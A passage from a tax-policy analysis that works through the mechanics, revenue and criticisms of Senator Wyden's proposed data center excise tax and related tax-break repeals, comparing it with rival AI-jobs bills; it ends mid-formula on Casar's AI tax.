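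A local operator that rents a few racks to a hyperscaler could apparently lose its exemption and owe tax on all its sales, so it might turn that customer away. Congress could avoid this by taxing only the operator's sales to hyperscalers.

### Who would pay, and at what rate

The data center's operator would owe the tax. The white paper describes the operator as the party that runs and maintains the data center and can sell its services. The operator is often the legal owner, but if another company runs the site, that company would pay.

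The operator is harder to identify when two companies share the work. Suppose a landlord charges $100 million a year for a building with power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own servers and sells $500 million of cloud computing. Both companies run part of the site and sell a service from it. At 3 percent, the tax would be $3 million if the landlord is the operator and $15 million if the tenant is.

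The tax would apply to gross receipts, meaning revenue with no deduction for costs. Wyden's staff gave no exact rate in August. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, has published calculations for a 3 percent rate, while Lautz and colleagues used 4 percent to illustrate the effect. The examples here assume 3 percent.

A low rate on revenue can be a high rate on profit:

Tax as a share of profit = tax rate / profit margin

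A 3 percent tax on revenue would take a tenth of the profit of an operator that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and almost a third of the profit of one that keeps 10 cents. An operator that lost money would still owe the tax. Because the tax doesn't depend on profit, it would bring in steadier receipts than a corporate income tax, which companies can avoid for years while they deduct the cost of new equipment, but this is also the main reason people object to it.

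### Equipment from before 2024

Many data centers are older than the AI boom, which the staff date from the end of 2023. Operators other than the largest would therefore get relief for assets they put into service before 2024. If *P* is the original cost of those assets and *A* the original cost of everything in the data center, then:

Tax = rate × gross receipts × (1 − *P* / *A*)

The white paper gives the example of a data center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025. The older assets make up a fifth of the total, so the tax falls by 20 percent. With receipts of $100 million and a 3 percent rate, the operator would owe $2.4 million instead of $3 million.

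Nextgov/FCW's headline, *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026), is therefore too narrow. The operator of an old data center would owe some tax as soon as it added newer equipment, and the largest companies would get no relief even for a site they finished in 2015.

For everyone else, the relief would shrink as they replaced servers, which wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. For example, the operator of a data center from 2022 with a $400 million building and $600 million of servers would owe nothing at first. If the operator replaced the servers in 2028 with new ones costing $1.2 billion, the building would be 25 percent of the total cost, and the operator would owe 75 percent of the full tax.

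The formula could also reward operators for keeping old machines. If this operator added the new servers without removing the old ones, assets from before 2024 would make up $1 billion of the $2.2 billion total, and the tax would fall by 45 percent instead of 25. Original cost does not decline with age, so the old servers would count in full even if they were barely used. The Treasury could prevent this by counting only equipment in regular use.

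### Companies that are their own customers

A tax on revenue works easily when a data center sells computing to other companies. It fails when a company runs its own AI service in its own data center, because the company does not bill itself for the computing and so has no data center receipts to report. Its revenue comes from subscribers, who pay for the whole service, including the work of researchers, designers and sales staff.

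Companies could exploit this in other ways. For example, an operator might sell computing cheaply to an AI company in which it owns a large stake and profit from the shares instead.

Wyden's staff proposed using a data center's costs to calculate its minimum revenue. This minimum would include part of the cost of buildings and equipment, a year's expenses, and a markup that reflects typical profits in the technology industry. Tax authorities use a similar method, called cost-plus transfer pricing, to estimate what an outside buyer would have paid when one part of a multinational company sells to another.

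Let *K* be the cost of the buildings and equipment, *a* the share of it that counts each year, *E* the yearly expenses and *m* the markup. If the markup applies to all the costs, then:

Deemed minimum gross receipts = (*a* × *K* + *E*) × (1 + *m*)

The operator would pay tax on this amount or on its actual gross receipts, whichever was greater.

In an example with invented numbers, a hyperscaler spends $5 billion on a data center, $1 billion for the building and $4 billion for servers. One-fifth of that cost counts each year.

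| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| One-fifth of the $5 billion cost | $1,000 million |
| Electricity | $120 million |
| Wages | $30 million |
| Rent and maintenance | $50 million |
| Total costs | $1,200 million |
| Markup of 25% | $300 million |
| Deemed minimum gross receipts | $1,500 million |

The tax then depends on how much computing the hyperscaler sells to others:

| Use of the data center | Actual receipts | Tax at 3% without the minimum | Tax at 3% with the minimum |
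|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the company's own AI service | $0 | $0 | $45 million |
| Half for its own service, half for sale | $900 million | $27 million | $45 million |
| All for sale | $1,800 million | $54 million | $54 million |

The minimum closes most of the gap between a company that uses its computing itself and one that sells it. The remaining gap depends on how closely the markup matches real profits. If outside customers would pay $1.8 billion for the same computing, a company that uses all of it itself still has an advantage of $9 million a year.

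The tax depends most on the share of building and equipment costs that counts each year, which the staff left open. If that share were a tenth instead of a fifth, the tax on the company's own use would fall from $45 million to about $26 million. Cutting the markup from 25 to 10 percent would only lower it to about $40 million. The markup would matter more for a data center with cheap equipment and high running costs.

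A formula that starts from costs would also make an operator with higher costs appear to have higher revenue. If a rise in electricity prices added $100 million to the yearly expenses in the example, the tax on the company's own use would go up by $3.75 million, even though the data center produced no more than before.

New data centers may pay tax on the minimum while they are still finding customers. Suppose the site in the example brings in $1 billion in its first year and $2 billion in its second. The operator pays tax on the minimum of $1.5 billion in the first year and on its actual receipts in the second. It is therefore taxed on $3.5 billion after receiving only $3 billion, which costs it an extra $15 million. The staff suggested that a limited tax credit might offset such an excess in the following year but did not commit to one.

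### The largest operators and customers

The minimum would apply only where very large companies are involved. The white paper offers two possible thresholds:

| Test | Threshold | Data centers under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Massive operator | Data center assets that originally cost more than $25 billion | Every one the company owns, leases or operates |
| Major customer | At least $2 billion a year in spending on data center services | Every one that provides more than half its services to the customer |

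Hyperscalers would easily exceed the $25 billion threshold. The staff estimate that hyperscalers will spend roughly $700 billion on data centers this year. If five companies split that equally, each would pass $25 billion in a little over nine weeks.

The test for customers covers AI developers that rent computing instead of owning data centers. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on computing and uses 60 percent of a site that belongs to a smaller operator. The minimum would apply to that site, so the operator could not reduce its tax by charging the developer an artificially low price and taking payment in some other form. The operator would owe any extra tax but could try to pass it on in the rent.

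Both tests leave gaps. If two major customers each used 45 percent of a data center, the minimum, read literally, would not apply because neither used more than half, even though 90 percent of the computing went to companies the rule is aimed at. A company with $20 billion of data center assets, all used for its own AI products, would have no outside sales and would fall below the operator threshold. It might owe nothing, unless its own running costs counted toward the $2 billion test for customers. Congress could close this gap by applying the minimum to every taxable data center, but smaller operators would then have to do a complicated calculation each year.

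A company can also control a data center without owning it or being its customer yet. A hyperscaler may promise, before construction starts, to lease the whole site for many years, and the developer uses that promise to get a bank loan. The staff would extend the minimum to financing, guarantees and similar arrangements that amount to control. Lautz and colleagues warn that this language could cover anyone with a complicated financial connection to a data center. Who is covered would depend largely on how the Treasury defined control, since a bank that lends on ordinary terms has little say in how the site is run.

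### Data centers abroad and in space

The excise tax would cover data centers in the United States, so an AI company could in principle serve American customers from Canada without owing it. In August, Wyden's staff had not decided how to address this. They wanted to consider the US lead in advanced data centers and how much obstacles other than tax would deter companies from leaving.

US export controls limit where companies can send advanced AI chips, and large supplies of electricity are scarce in many countries. Distance also slows a chatbot's replies a little, but it matters much less for training a model, which can take weeks and has no customer waiting. Training would therefore probably be the easiest work to move abroad.

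The rules for data centers in space are stricter. Several companies plan to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight can power them almost constantly. The tax would apply to any services these data centers provided to US customers. If an owner argued that its data center was not a US asset, American customers would have to deduct tax from their payments and send it to the government. With a withholding rate of 3 percent, a company that rented $10 million of computing in orbit would pay the operator $9.7 million and the Treasury $300,000.

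This would treat a satellite serving American customers more harshly than a data center in Toronto that did the same. The same withholding method could work for foreign data centers, although treaties and trade agreements might hinder it.

### Bonus depreciation

None of the four tax breaks is only for data centers. The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, objects to Wyden calling them incentives, arguing that they are general rules that apply to many kinds of investment. The staff answers that companies are already building data centers as fast as they can, so the government gives up revenue without getting more construction.

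The tax break that matters most for servers is bonus depreciation, which lets owners deduct the whole cost of equipment in the first year. Thomson Reuters identifies the provision at issue as section 168(k) of the Internal Revenue Code. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* notes that the 2025 tax law made the 100 percent deduction permanent. The deduction covers servers and much of the cooling equipment but generally not the building's shell, which owners deduct over 39 years.

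Without the bonus, a company would deduct the cost of servers on the ordinary five-year schedule. The deductions would span six tax years because the rules generally treat equipment as entering use in the middle of the first year. The next table shows what each method is worth to a profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers and pays the federal corporate rate of 21 percent.

| Year | Tax saved with bonus depreciation | Ordinary deduction | Tax saved with ordinary deduction |
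|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $210.0 million | $200.0 million | $42.0 million |
| 2 | $0 | $320.0 million | $67.2 million |
| 3 | $0 | $192.0 million | $40.3 million |
| 4 | $0 | $115.2 million | $24.2 million |
| 5 | $0 | $115.2 million | $24.2 million |
| 6 | $0 | $57.6 million | $12.1 million |
| Total | $210.0 million | $1,000.0 million | $210.0 million |

The company saves $210 million either way, but bonus depreciation lets it keep an extra $168 million in the first year and pay it back over the next five. This works like an interest-free loan from the government. If the company could earn or borrow at 8 percent, the loan is worth about $26 million today, or 2.6 percent of the price of the servers. At 5 percent, it is worth about $17 million.

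Bonus depreciation can look like a large or a small tax break, depending on whether postponed tax is counted as a saving. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That figure covers every kind of break, but whatever part of it came from bonus depreciation is mostly tax that the companies will pay later. But the postponement can last a long time. A company that buys $1 billion of servers every year builds up about $378 million in postponed tax by the fifth year and keeps postponing that amount as long as it keeps buying. If its purchases grow each year, so does the postponed tax.

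The deduction directly helps only companies with taxable profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make a profit, as Ramzanali points out, so they owe no federal corporate income tax. They can carry the unused deductions forward, or rent servers from a profitable company that uses the deduction and may charge less as a result. Ending bonus depreciation would therefore directly raise taxes on the profitable hyperscalers, while the excise tax could also apply to operators that lose money.

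The excise tax would probably cost most operators more than losing bonus depreciation. The data center in the earlier example has $4 billion of servers, so losing bonus depreciation on them would cost the hyperscaler about $104 million at an 8 percent discount rate. At a 3 percent rate, the excise tax on the minimum would be $45 million a year, and the total paid would exceed $104 million in the third year. The comparison could change if the company replaced its servers often, since it would lose the bonus on each new set.

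The white paper would end the bonus deduction for assets bought "to build and supply a new data center", so a company that filled an old building with new AI servers might keep it. The excise tax, however, would treat those servers as new. Hyperscalers could then save money by refitting old sites until they ran out of suitable buildings. The deduction rule could remove this advantage by applying a single cutoff date to each piece of equipment, as the excise tax would.

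### The research credit

The Senate Finance Committee release adds "research and development tax credits" to the breaks that data centers would lose. Unlike bonus depreciation, a credit reduces the tax bill itself, and the company does not pay the saving back later.

Under the simpler of the two methods in the tax code, a company with a steady history of research gets:

Credit = 14% × (this year's research spending − half the average of the previous three years)

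Qualifying spending includes researchers' wages but not servers that a company buys. It can include what the company pays to use others' computers for research, so an AI developer that rents a data center to run experiments may get a credit for part of the rent.

Suppose a developer's only qualifying expense is $1 billion a year of rented computing. Half of its past average is $500 million, so the credit is $70 million. Another rule reduces the company's deductions, which offsets about a fifth of the credit and leaves roughly $55 million a year. The interest-free loan on $1 billion of purchased servers is a one-time benefit worth $26 million.

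The release's short description is unclear about whose research would lose the credit under the October addition, and the effect depends on that. If the draft denies it only to operators for work on the data centers themselves, such as better cooling systems, the amounts involved are small. If it denies the credit for computing that AI developers rent, some developers could lose more than the operators they rent from would lose without bonus depreciation. It would also discourage research in particular, which governments usually subsidize because other companies benefit from the results.

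### Opportunity Zones

Opportunity Zones give tax relief to investors rather than to the companies that run data centers. An investor who has made a capital gain, for example by selling shares, can put it into a fund that invests in the zones. Under rules that start in 2027, the investor can put off the tax on that gain for five years and then pay it on only 90 percent of the gain, or 70 percent if the fund specializes in rural zones. Growth in the investment is tax-free after ten years.

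Suppose an investor puts a $100 million gain into a data center, and the investment doubles in value over ten years. The table uses the top federal rate on individuals' capital gains, 23.8 percent, and assumes the investor pays the tax on the original gain with other money.

| | Outside a zone | Ordinary zone | Rural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the first gain | $23.8 million, at once | $21.4 million, after five years | $16.7 million, after five years |
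| Tax on the growth | $23.8 million | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $47.6 million | $21.4 million | $16.7 million |

The rural rate matters because developers often look for cheap land outside cities. Wyden's staff proposed to bar Opportunity Zone funds from investing in new data centers, arguing that data centers create few lasting jobs or other direct benefits for low-income communities. The argument about jobs is fairly strong, since a finished data center employs few people for its cost. It can still pay substantial property taxes, unless the local government has waived them to attract it. Of the four changes, this one would probably do the least to slow the building boom, because hyperscalers can pay for construction without these funds.

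### Real estate investment trusts

A real estate investment trust (REIT) is a company that owns property and collects rent. It has to pay out at least 90 percent of its taxable income to shareholders and can deduct those dividends, so it usually owes little or no corporate income tax. Equinix and Digital Realty, two of the largest data center landlords, are REITs.

If a REIT earns $100 million in rent after expenses and pays it all out, shareholders receive $100 million. An ordinary company with the same income would first pay $21 million in corporate tax and could pay out only $79 million. How much this matters depends on who owns the shares:

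| Shareholder | Total federal tax on $100 million through a REIT | Through an ordinary company |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund that pays no tax | $0 | $21.0 million |
| Individual in the top bracket | $33.4 million | $39.8 million |

The gap is smaller for the individual because REIT dividends face a higher personal tax rate than most other dividends. Pension funds and other tax-exempt investors would lose the most if the treatment ended, although the public debate is mostly about technology companies.

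The white paper proposes excluding rent from new data centers from the REIT rules, which Congress could do in two ways. It could tax that rent at the corporate rate and leave the rest of the company's income alone, or it could stop counting the rent toward the tests a company must pass to remain a REIT. One test requires at least 75 percent of a company's income to come from real estate, so a company that got 30 percent of its income from new data centers would fail and could owe corporate tax on everything, including rent from older sites. To avoid that, it could move its new data centers into a separate company or sell them to a hyperscaler.

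## Costs, revenue and the objections to taxing data centers

Wyden's proposed federal tax on data centers only loosely matches the costs of his workers bill. The bill's largest predictable cost, higher regular benefits, would fall on state accounts and the employers who pay into them, and the tax would not help cover it. By a rough estimate, a 3 percent tax could pay for Transition Wages for 100,000 workers a year, but probably not for a million.

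### The estimates so far

The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimates what tax changes would raise. Neither has published figures for the October drafts, and the Senate Finance Committee release includes none. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supports the tax, urged Wyden in August to have the Joint Committee calculate the revenue from ending bonus depreciation.

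The closest published estimate is for Senator Warner's July bill, which would also deny bonus depreciation to data centers. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation expect that bill to raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, with a range of $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion. The bill would cover only data centers that do at least 20 percent of their work for AI, and would exempt buildings with a high environmental rating. For the central estimate, the Tax Foundation team assumes that half of data centers meet the AI threshold and a tenth of those are exempt, which leaves 45 percent of the investment covered.

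Wyden's August proposal had neither condition. Scaling up the estimate to all data centers gives

$29.9 billion / 0.45 = about $66 billion over ten years.

This is probably too high for Wyden's version, which would apply only to new data centers.

The depreciation change would also raise most of its money early. In the estimate for Warner's bill, $26 billion of the $29.9 billion arrives in the first four years, and the government loses revenue from 2034 on because companies would then be taking the deductions they had to postpone. A permanent benefit needs a steadier source of money, so the excise tax matters more for workers than the depreciation change does.

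### Which benefits the tax could pay for

| Part of the workers bill | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Higher regular benefits | State accounts, from payroll taxes on employers |
| Extended benefits | Mostly the federal government, under the 2025 bill |
| Jobseeker's allowance | The federal government, under the 2025 bill |
| Transition Wages | Not disclosed, but probably the federal government |

At mid-2026 claim levels and an average benefit of $454 a week, regular benefits cost roughly $44 billion a year. If raising benefits from 50 to 75 percent of former wages increased the average by half, states would need another $22 billion a year. Employers such as supermarkets and hospitals would help pay for this through their payroll taxes, whether or not they used AI. The excise tax could ease that burden only if Congress gave some of the revenue to the states.

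The jobseeker's allowance could be the largest new federal cost while unemployment is low. It would cost $13 billion a year for every million people who received $250 in an average week. Roughly 5 million unemployed people were not claiming regular benefits in mid-2026, and students and retirees looking for a few hours' work could add to the number of potential recipients.

### Whether the law would reserve the money for workers

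The headline of Wyden's release describes an excise tax "to Fund Worker Assistance", but the release mentions no trust fund or other legal link between the tax and the benefits. The public accounts don't show whether the draft text contains one.

In August, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff intended the "Data Center Public Investment" tax to serve a wider purpose, supporting both workers and communities, including those facing higher energy prices. Helping people harmed by AI was "a priority" for Wyden, which leaves room for others. Public Citizen has already suggested several, including lower electricity bills for poorer households, clean energy grants and AI literacy programs, each of which would leave less money for displaced workers.

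Two House members have proposed taxes whose revenue would be reserved for specific purposes. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would tax the electricity that data centers use and assign fixed shares of the proceeds to particular funds, including one-fifth to the federal fund for cleaning up hazardous waste. Representative Greg Casar of Texas would put the revenue from his proposed AI tax into a trust fund for job programs, Thomson Reuters reports.

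A similar clause in Wyden's draft would make it harder to spend the money elsewhere, but it would not guarantee that workers got more help overall. Congress could cut other job-training money by the same amount. If the law allowed Transition Wages to draw only on the fund, payments would have to stop when the fund ran out. Workers would be safer with a legal right to the benefit, however much the tax raised.

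### Transition Wages for 100,000 and for a million workers

Wyden has not disclosed the weekly payment, so the first table uses two amounts. One is the recent national average benefit of $454. The other is $800, which the Alabama worker who had earned $1,200 a week would receive under the workers bill. The figures are based on every worker drawing benefits for the full 26 weeks, and they exclude tuition and administrative costs.

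Cost = number of workers × 26 × weekly payment

| Workers a year | At $454 a week | At $800 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 1 million | $11.8 billion | $20.8 billion |

The tax's yield depends on data centers' total revenue, which nobody reports but which can be approximated from construction spending. In *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, written for the Cato Institute, Michel (2026) uses a model data center that costs $1 billion to build and earns $220 million a year in revenue. At that ratio, the roughly $700 billion that Wyden's staff expect hyperscalers to spend this year would eventually produce $154 billion a year in revenue. Three years of building at the same pace would produce $462 billion a year.

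| Taxable receipts a year | Yield at 1% | Yield at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $154 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| $462 billion | $4.6 billion | $13.9 billion |

A 3 percent tax on even the smaller base would pay for benefits for 100,000 workers. Paying a million workers $800 a week would require taxing $693 billion of receipts at 3 percent, or about $2.1 trillion at 1 percent.

The receipts could be lower than this because hyperscalers spend some of the $700 billion abroad, or higher because AI servers wear out quickly and companies have to recover their cost sooner than that of a building. Either way, the Treasury's net gain would be smaller than the receipts, because an excise tax is a business cost that reduces taxable profits and wages. Official estimates usually subtract between a fifth and a quarter to account for this.

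Fewer than 50,000 people a year entered training through Trade Adjustment Assistance in the mid-2000s. A Transition Wages program for 100,000 people would be more than twice as large, so the tax looks sufficient to fund it in ordinary years, but not to fund everything the federal government would owe under the workers bill. A jobseeker's allowance with a million recipients could use up nearly all the revenue from the larger base.

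### When revenue falls and claims rise

The effect of a slump on the package depends on what causes it. If companies lay off workers because AI works well, they will buy more computing, and the tax will bring in more money just as more people need help. If AI disappoints investors and the economy shrinks, data centers will lose customers while claims rise. The next table gives an invented example of the second case, with benefits of $800 a week and a 3 percent tax.

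| | Good year | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable receipts | $462 billion | $370 billion |
| Tax revenue | $13.9 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Transition Wages | $4.2 billion (200,000 workers) | $12.5 billion (600,000 workers) |
| Extended benefits | $0 | $41.6 billion (1 million people in an average week) |
| Balance | $9.7 billion surplus | $43.0 billion deficit |

The fall in revenue accounts for only $2.8 billion of the change. The rest comes from higher spending, so there would be a deficit even if revenue had held steady. To cover one year like this, the government would have to borrow or save the surplus from more than four good years. The federal government normally borrows in a recession, which helps support spending, so the deficit would put workers at risk mainly if the law limited benefits to what the tax had raised.

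Tying a tax to companies' costs or to the unemployment rate can steady its revenue. Wyden's staff proposed a minimum tax on the largest operators based on their costs, which fall more slowly than sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Casar's two tax rates would start at 2 and 3 percent when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and rise with unemployment. Casar's approach would bring in more in a slump caused by AI, but in an ordinary recession it would raise taxes on companies whose sales were already falling.

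### Should all investment get the same tax treatment?

Lautz and colleagues want the tax code to let every business recover its investment costs the same way and then tax the profits. Suppose a company is choosing between $100 million of servers and $100 million of warehouse robots. Without bonus depreciation, the servers would cost about $2.6 million more in today's money, at an 8 percent discount rate. The robots would keep the deduction even if they replaced more workers.

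Wyden's staff cite the pace of construction in reply. That pace is a good reason to expect little harm from ending the deduction, but it doesn't explain why a data center should lose the deduction when an equally booming car factory would keep it.

The neutrality principle can also support higher taxes on equipment in general. Thomson Reuters reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, wants depreciation rules that treat AI and automation about the same as labor. Employers pay Social Security and Medicare taxes on a clerk's wages but not on the software that replaces the clerk, and taxing servers and robots alike would not change that.

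*Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026), from the Real Estate Roundtable's newsletter, Roundtable Weekly, makes the complaint about unequal treatment more sharply, calling the changes "discriminatory tax penalties". The industry group's members have a direct interest, since many invest through real estate investment trusts. Still, the description fits the changes to bonus depreciation and the trust rules fairly well, though it fits the Opportunity Zone change poorly because Congress already excludes some businesses from the zones, such as golf courses and liquor stores.

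### Taxing operators that make little profit

Michel objects above all to taxing revenue. The model data center he uses, which comes from the Tax Foundation's Jared Walczak, has revenue of $220 million and a profit of 15 percent, or $33 million. A 3 percent tax takes $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. Michel adds this to the federal, state and local taxes the data center would already owe:

| Location | Taxes as a share of profit now | With a 3% excise tax |
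|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 24% | 44% |
| Santa Clara County, California | 80% | 100% |

At a 10 percent profit margin, the total would exceed all the profit in four of the 12 places Michel compares. He concludes that the tax could end new data center development.

The calculation shows a weakness of the tax, but the conclusion is too strong. Existing taxes account for most of the burden in Santa Clara, and a company can build in Charlotte instead. Michel also seems to count the whole $6.6 million as a loss. Businesses can usually deduct excise taxes, which would save this company up to $1.4 million in federal income tax and reduce the extra burden to about 16 percent of profit. The model keeps prices fixed, although an operator might recover part of the tax from its customers.

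Wyden's staff expect hyperscalers to pay most of the tax. They probably would pay the most in dollars, because they have the most data centers, but Michel is right that the tax would take the largest share of profit from operators with thin margins. An exemption for each operator's first $100 million of receipts would help small companies without costing much revenue.

### Who would bear the tax

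The operator would pay the tax, but its customers, shareholders, suppliers or staff could bear the cost. To pass on a 3 percent tax in full, an operator would have to raise prices by about 3.1 percent, because the tax applies to the increase too. Those higher prices would raise total costs by 1.9 percent for an AI developer that spends 60 percent of its budget on computing, and by 0.06 percent for a bank that spends 2 percent.

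How much of the tax operators could pass on to customers depends mostly on whether it slows construction. While computing is scarce, operators already charge what customers are willing to pay, so a new tax would come largely out of profits. If lower profits then led companies to build fewer data centers, computing would become scarcer and prices would rise. Wyden's staff expect building to continue at full speed, in which case owners would bear most of the tax. Critics who expect construction to fall have more reason to expect higher prices.

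Lautz and colleagues warn that gross receipts taxes can also pile up when each company in a chain pays tax on a price that already includes the last company's tax. Wyden's version would be less prone to this than a tax on all business sales, because it would apply only to data center operators. The tax could still pile up if one operator resold computing bought from another.

Companies could also respond by building abroad. In the example of a $5 billion data center that a hyperscaler uses itself, the tax was $45 million a year and the electricity bill was $120 million. The tax would therefore raise costs as much as a 38 percent increase in the price of power, enough to matter when a company chooses between two similar sites. Cato's Scott Lincicome, quoted by Thomson Reuters, warns that blocking data centers would send jobs and tax revenue overseas. But he also predicts that companies will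 build them in the United States "without all the subsidies", and he favors ending those subsidies, which is half of Wyden's plan.

Using the Tax Foundation's own model, Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill, which would end bonus depreciation, would shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. Wyden's plan would shrink it more because it covers more data centers and adds the excise tax, but nobody has estimated by how much.

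Local opposition may limit construction more than a low tax would. In *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Weidinger counts 47 ballot measures on data centers this year, most of them to restrict building. Voters favored allowing construction in only one, in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota. Wyden's plan relies on revenue from an industry that much of the public wants to restrain, and each project that voters stop reduces what the tax could raise.

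### The changes Public Citizen wants

Public Citizen's main addition would be a tax on the electricity data centers use. This has a practical advantage over a tax on revenue, because officials could meter the electricity without having to estimate a price for computing that a hyperscaler uses itself.

An electricity tax would have to be fairly high to replace the tax on receipts. Salinas proposes 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and expects $1.76 billion a year, enough to pay about 85,000 workers Transition Wages of $800 a week for 26 weeks. If the hyperscaler in the example paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its $120 million would buy 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours. At Salinas's rate, the tax on that electricity would be $15 million, a third of the tax on the company's receipts.

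The group would also lower the tax when an operator reduced household electricity rates by at least 1 percent. This would be hard to administer because regulators and utilities set those rates and many things affect them.

Public Citizen's other suggestions mostly deal with tax avoidance. Small operators would register with the Internal Revenue Service so that a hyperscaler could not use them to avoid the tax, and owners would register any data centers in space. Companies could not expand an old site to escape the tax on new ones. Public Citizen would also define a relevant data center as one that draws at least 20 megawatts, which would be much easier to check than the word "small" in the August proposal. The October release does include one of its earlier ideas, that Congress might also withdraw research tax credits.

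### Do data centers reflect the gains from replacing workers?

Data centers are easy to tax because they are large, expensive and hard to hide, but they are a poor measure of how many people AI replaces. A language model that helps a nurse write notes may use as much computing as one that replaces a clerk, and a video streaming service uses data centers without replacing the nurse or the clerk.

Most of the money saved by replacing a worker also goes elsewhere. Suppose an insurer dismisses a claims clerk who earned $78,000 a year and buys an AI service for $10,000, half of which pays for computing. The insurer also saves about $6,000 in payroll tax, so its profit rises by about $74,000. The table shows roughly how federal revenue would change each year if the clerk, who is single, stayed out of work.

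| Tax | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| Payroll taxes on the clerk's wages | −$11,900 |
| The clerk's income tax | −$8,300 |
| Corporate tax on the insurer's extra profit | +$15,500 |
| Excise tax of 3% on the computing | +$150 |

The excise tax would take about 139 years to pay for this clerk's 26 weeks of Transition Wages at $800 a week. The corporate tax would take less than a year and a half, but it would raise less if competition forced the insurer to cut its premiums.

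Lautz and colleagues argue against special taxes on AI, citing research showing that the gains from new technology mostly spread through the economy rather than staying with the inventors. That research also implies that a tax on AI's suppliers would miss most of what its users gain. PYMNTS, a financial news site, describes an alternative that would tax businesses and consumers on the tokens they use, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. But a token tax would also treat a nurse's use of AI the same as the use of AI to replace a clerk.

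Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center, that a tax aimed at AI probably can't both raise a lot of money and do much to slow AI down, because it raises little if AI use falls sharply. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively, for example through higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains. Such taxes would reach the insurer and its shareholders as well as the company that runs the servers.

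Much of their case rests on the national debt, which they note is on course to grow from 101 percent of annual economic output to 175 percent by 2056. Wyden's tax would hardly affect the debt, but retraining would cost far less. His staff also described the data center measures as a supplement to a higher corporate tax rate, not a replacement. The corporate rate is the more promising way to fund workers' benefits because it applies to the profits of every company that replaces staff with AI.

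## Other bills in Congress and the prospects of Wyden's

Wyden's package competes with many other proposals in Congress to address job losses from AI. Democrats disagree mainly about what to tax. Most bills on AI and jobs that have Republican sponsors would collect better information or subsidize training, and these have the best chance of becoming law. Wyden's package probably has to wait until at least 2029 unless a recession changes Republicans' minds, because until then it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

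| Proposal | Help for workers | Who pays | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's two drafts | Higher and longer unemployment benefits, income during retraining | Employers, the federal government and data center operators | A job loss; high unemployment for the extra weeks |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Higher unemployment benefits, paid service jobs | The largest technology companies | A job loss, for the benefits |
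| Casar's AI tax | New jobs in fields such as child care and housing | Large AI companies | Always in force, with a tax rate that rises with unemployment |
| Pressley's job guarantee | A job at $25 an hour or more | The federal government | A person's wish to work |
| Warner's data center bill | None | Owners of new AI data centers | New equipment entering use |
| Salinas's electricity tax | None for displaced workers in particular | Data centers | Electricity use |
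| Banks and Hickenlooper's data bill | Better information | The federal government | Mass layoffs, for employers' reports |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's tax credit | Training for current employees | The federal government | An employer's decision to train |

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

The closest rival to Wyden's package is the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced on September 24, 2026. It would create the AI Horizon Fund, a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). The money would come from three new taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits". Congress would also put in $30 billion at the start, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused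 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

Kelly would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of former wages for 26 weeks, the same figures as in Wyden's workers bill. Kelly would pay for the increase from the fund, while Wyden would leave the cost to state accounts and the employers who pay into them. At mid-2026 claim levels, the higher replacement rate might cost about $22 billion a year, so the initial $30 billion would cover it for about 16 months. After that, the benefits would depend on the new taxes. Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes might raise.

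Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the tax on AI use applies to "computational processing" but measures that processing in units of 10 kilobytes of data. A legal memo of roughly 1,700 words, which is about 10 kilobytes of plain text, would count as one unit and a two-megabyte picture as 200, although the memo may replace far more paid work.

Kelly's bill would do more than Wyden's for graduates who cannot find a first job. It would fund paid service positions that lead to careers built on human judgment and personal contact. In Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Gene Sperling praises these positions as a way for entry-level workers shut out of jobs by AI to gain experience. The Teamsters union and the American Federation of Teachers also support the bill. A year in such a job would give a graduate recent earnings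 and experience to show employers, which Wyden's $250 a week would not. The benefit would depend on how many positions the fund could pay for.

### Taxing AI to create jobs

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced on August 6, would spend its revenue on jobs instead of benefits. A new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department would give grants to states, cities, schools, unions and nonprofits that hire people. A summary by PRIA, a website that tracks how bills affect household finances, lists 17 fields for the grants, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could go to training.

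The tax has two possible bases, and a company would pay whichever amount was higher. Let *T* be the market value of the tokens its models process, and *R* its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with affiliated companies. At the starting rates:

Tax = the larger of 0.02 × *T* and 0.03 × *R*

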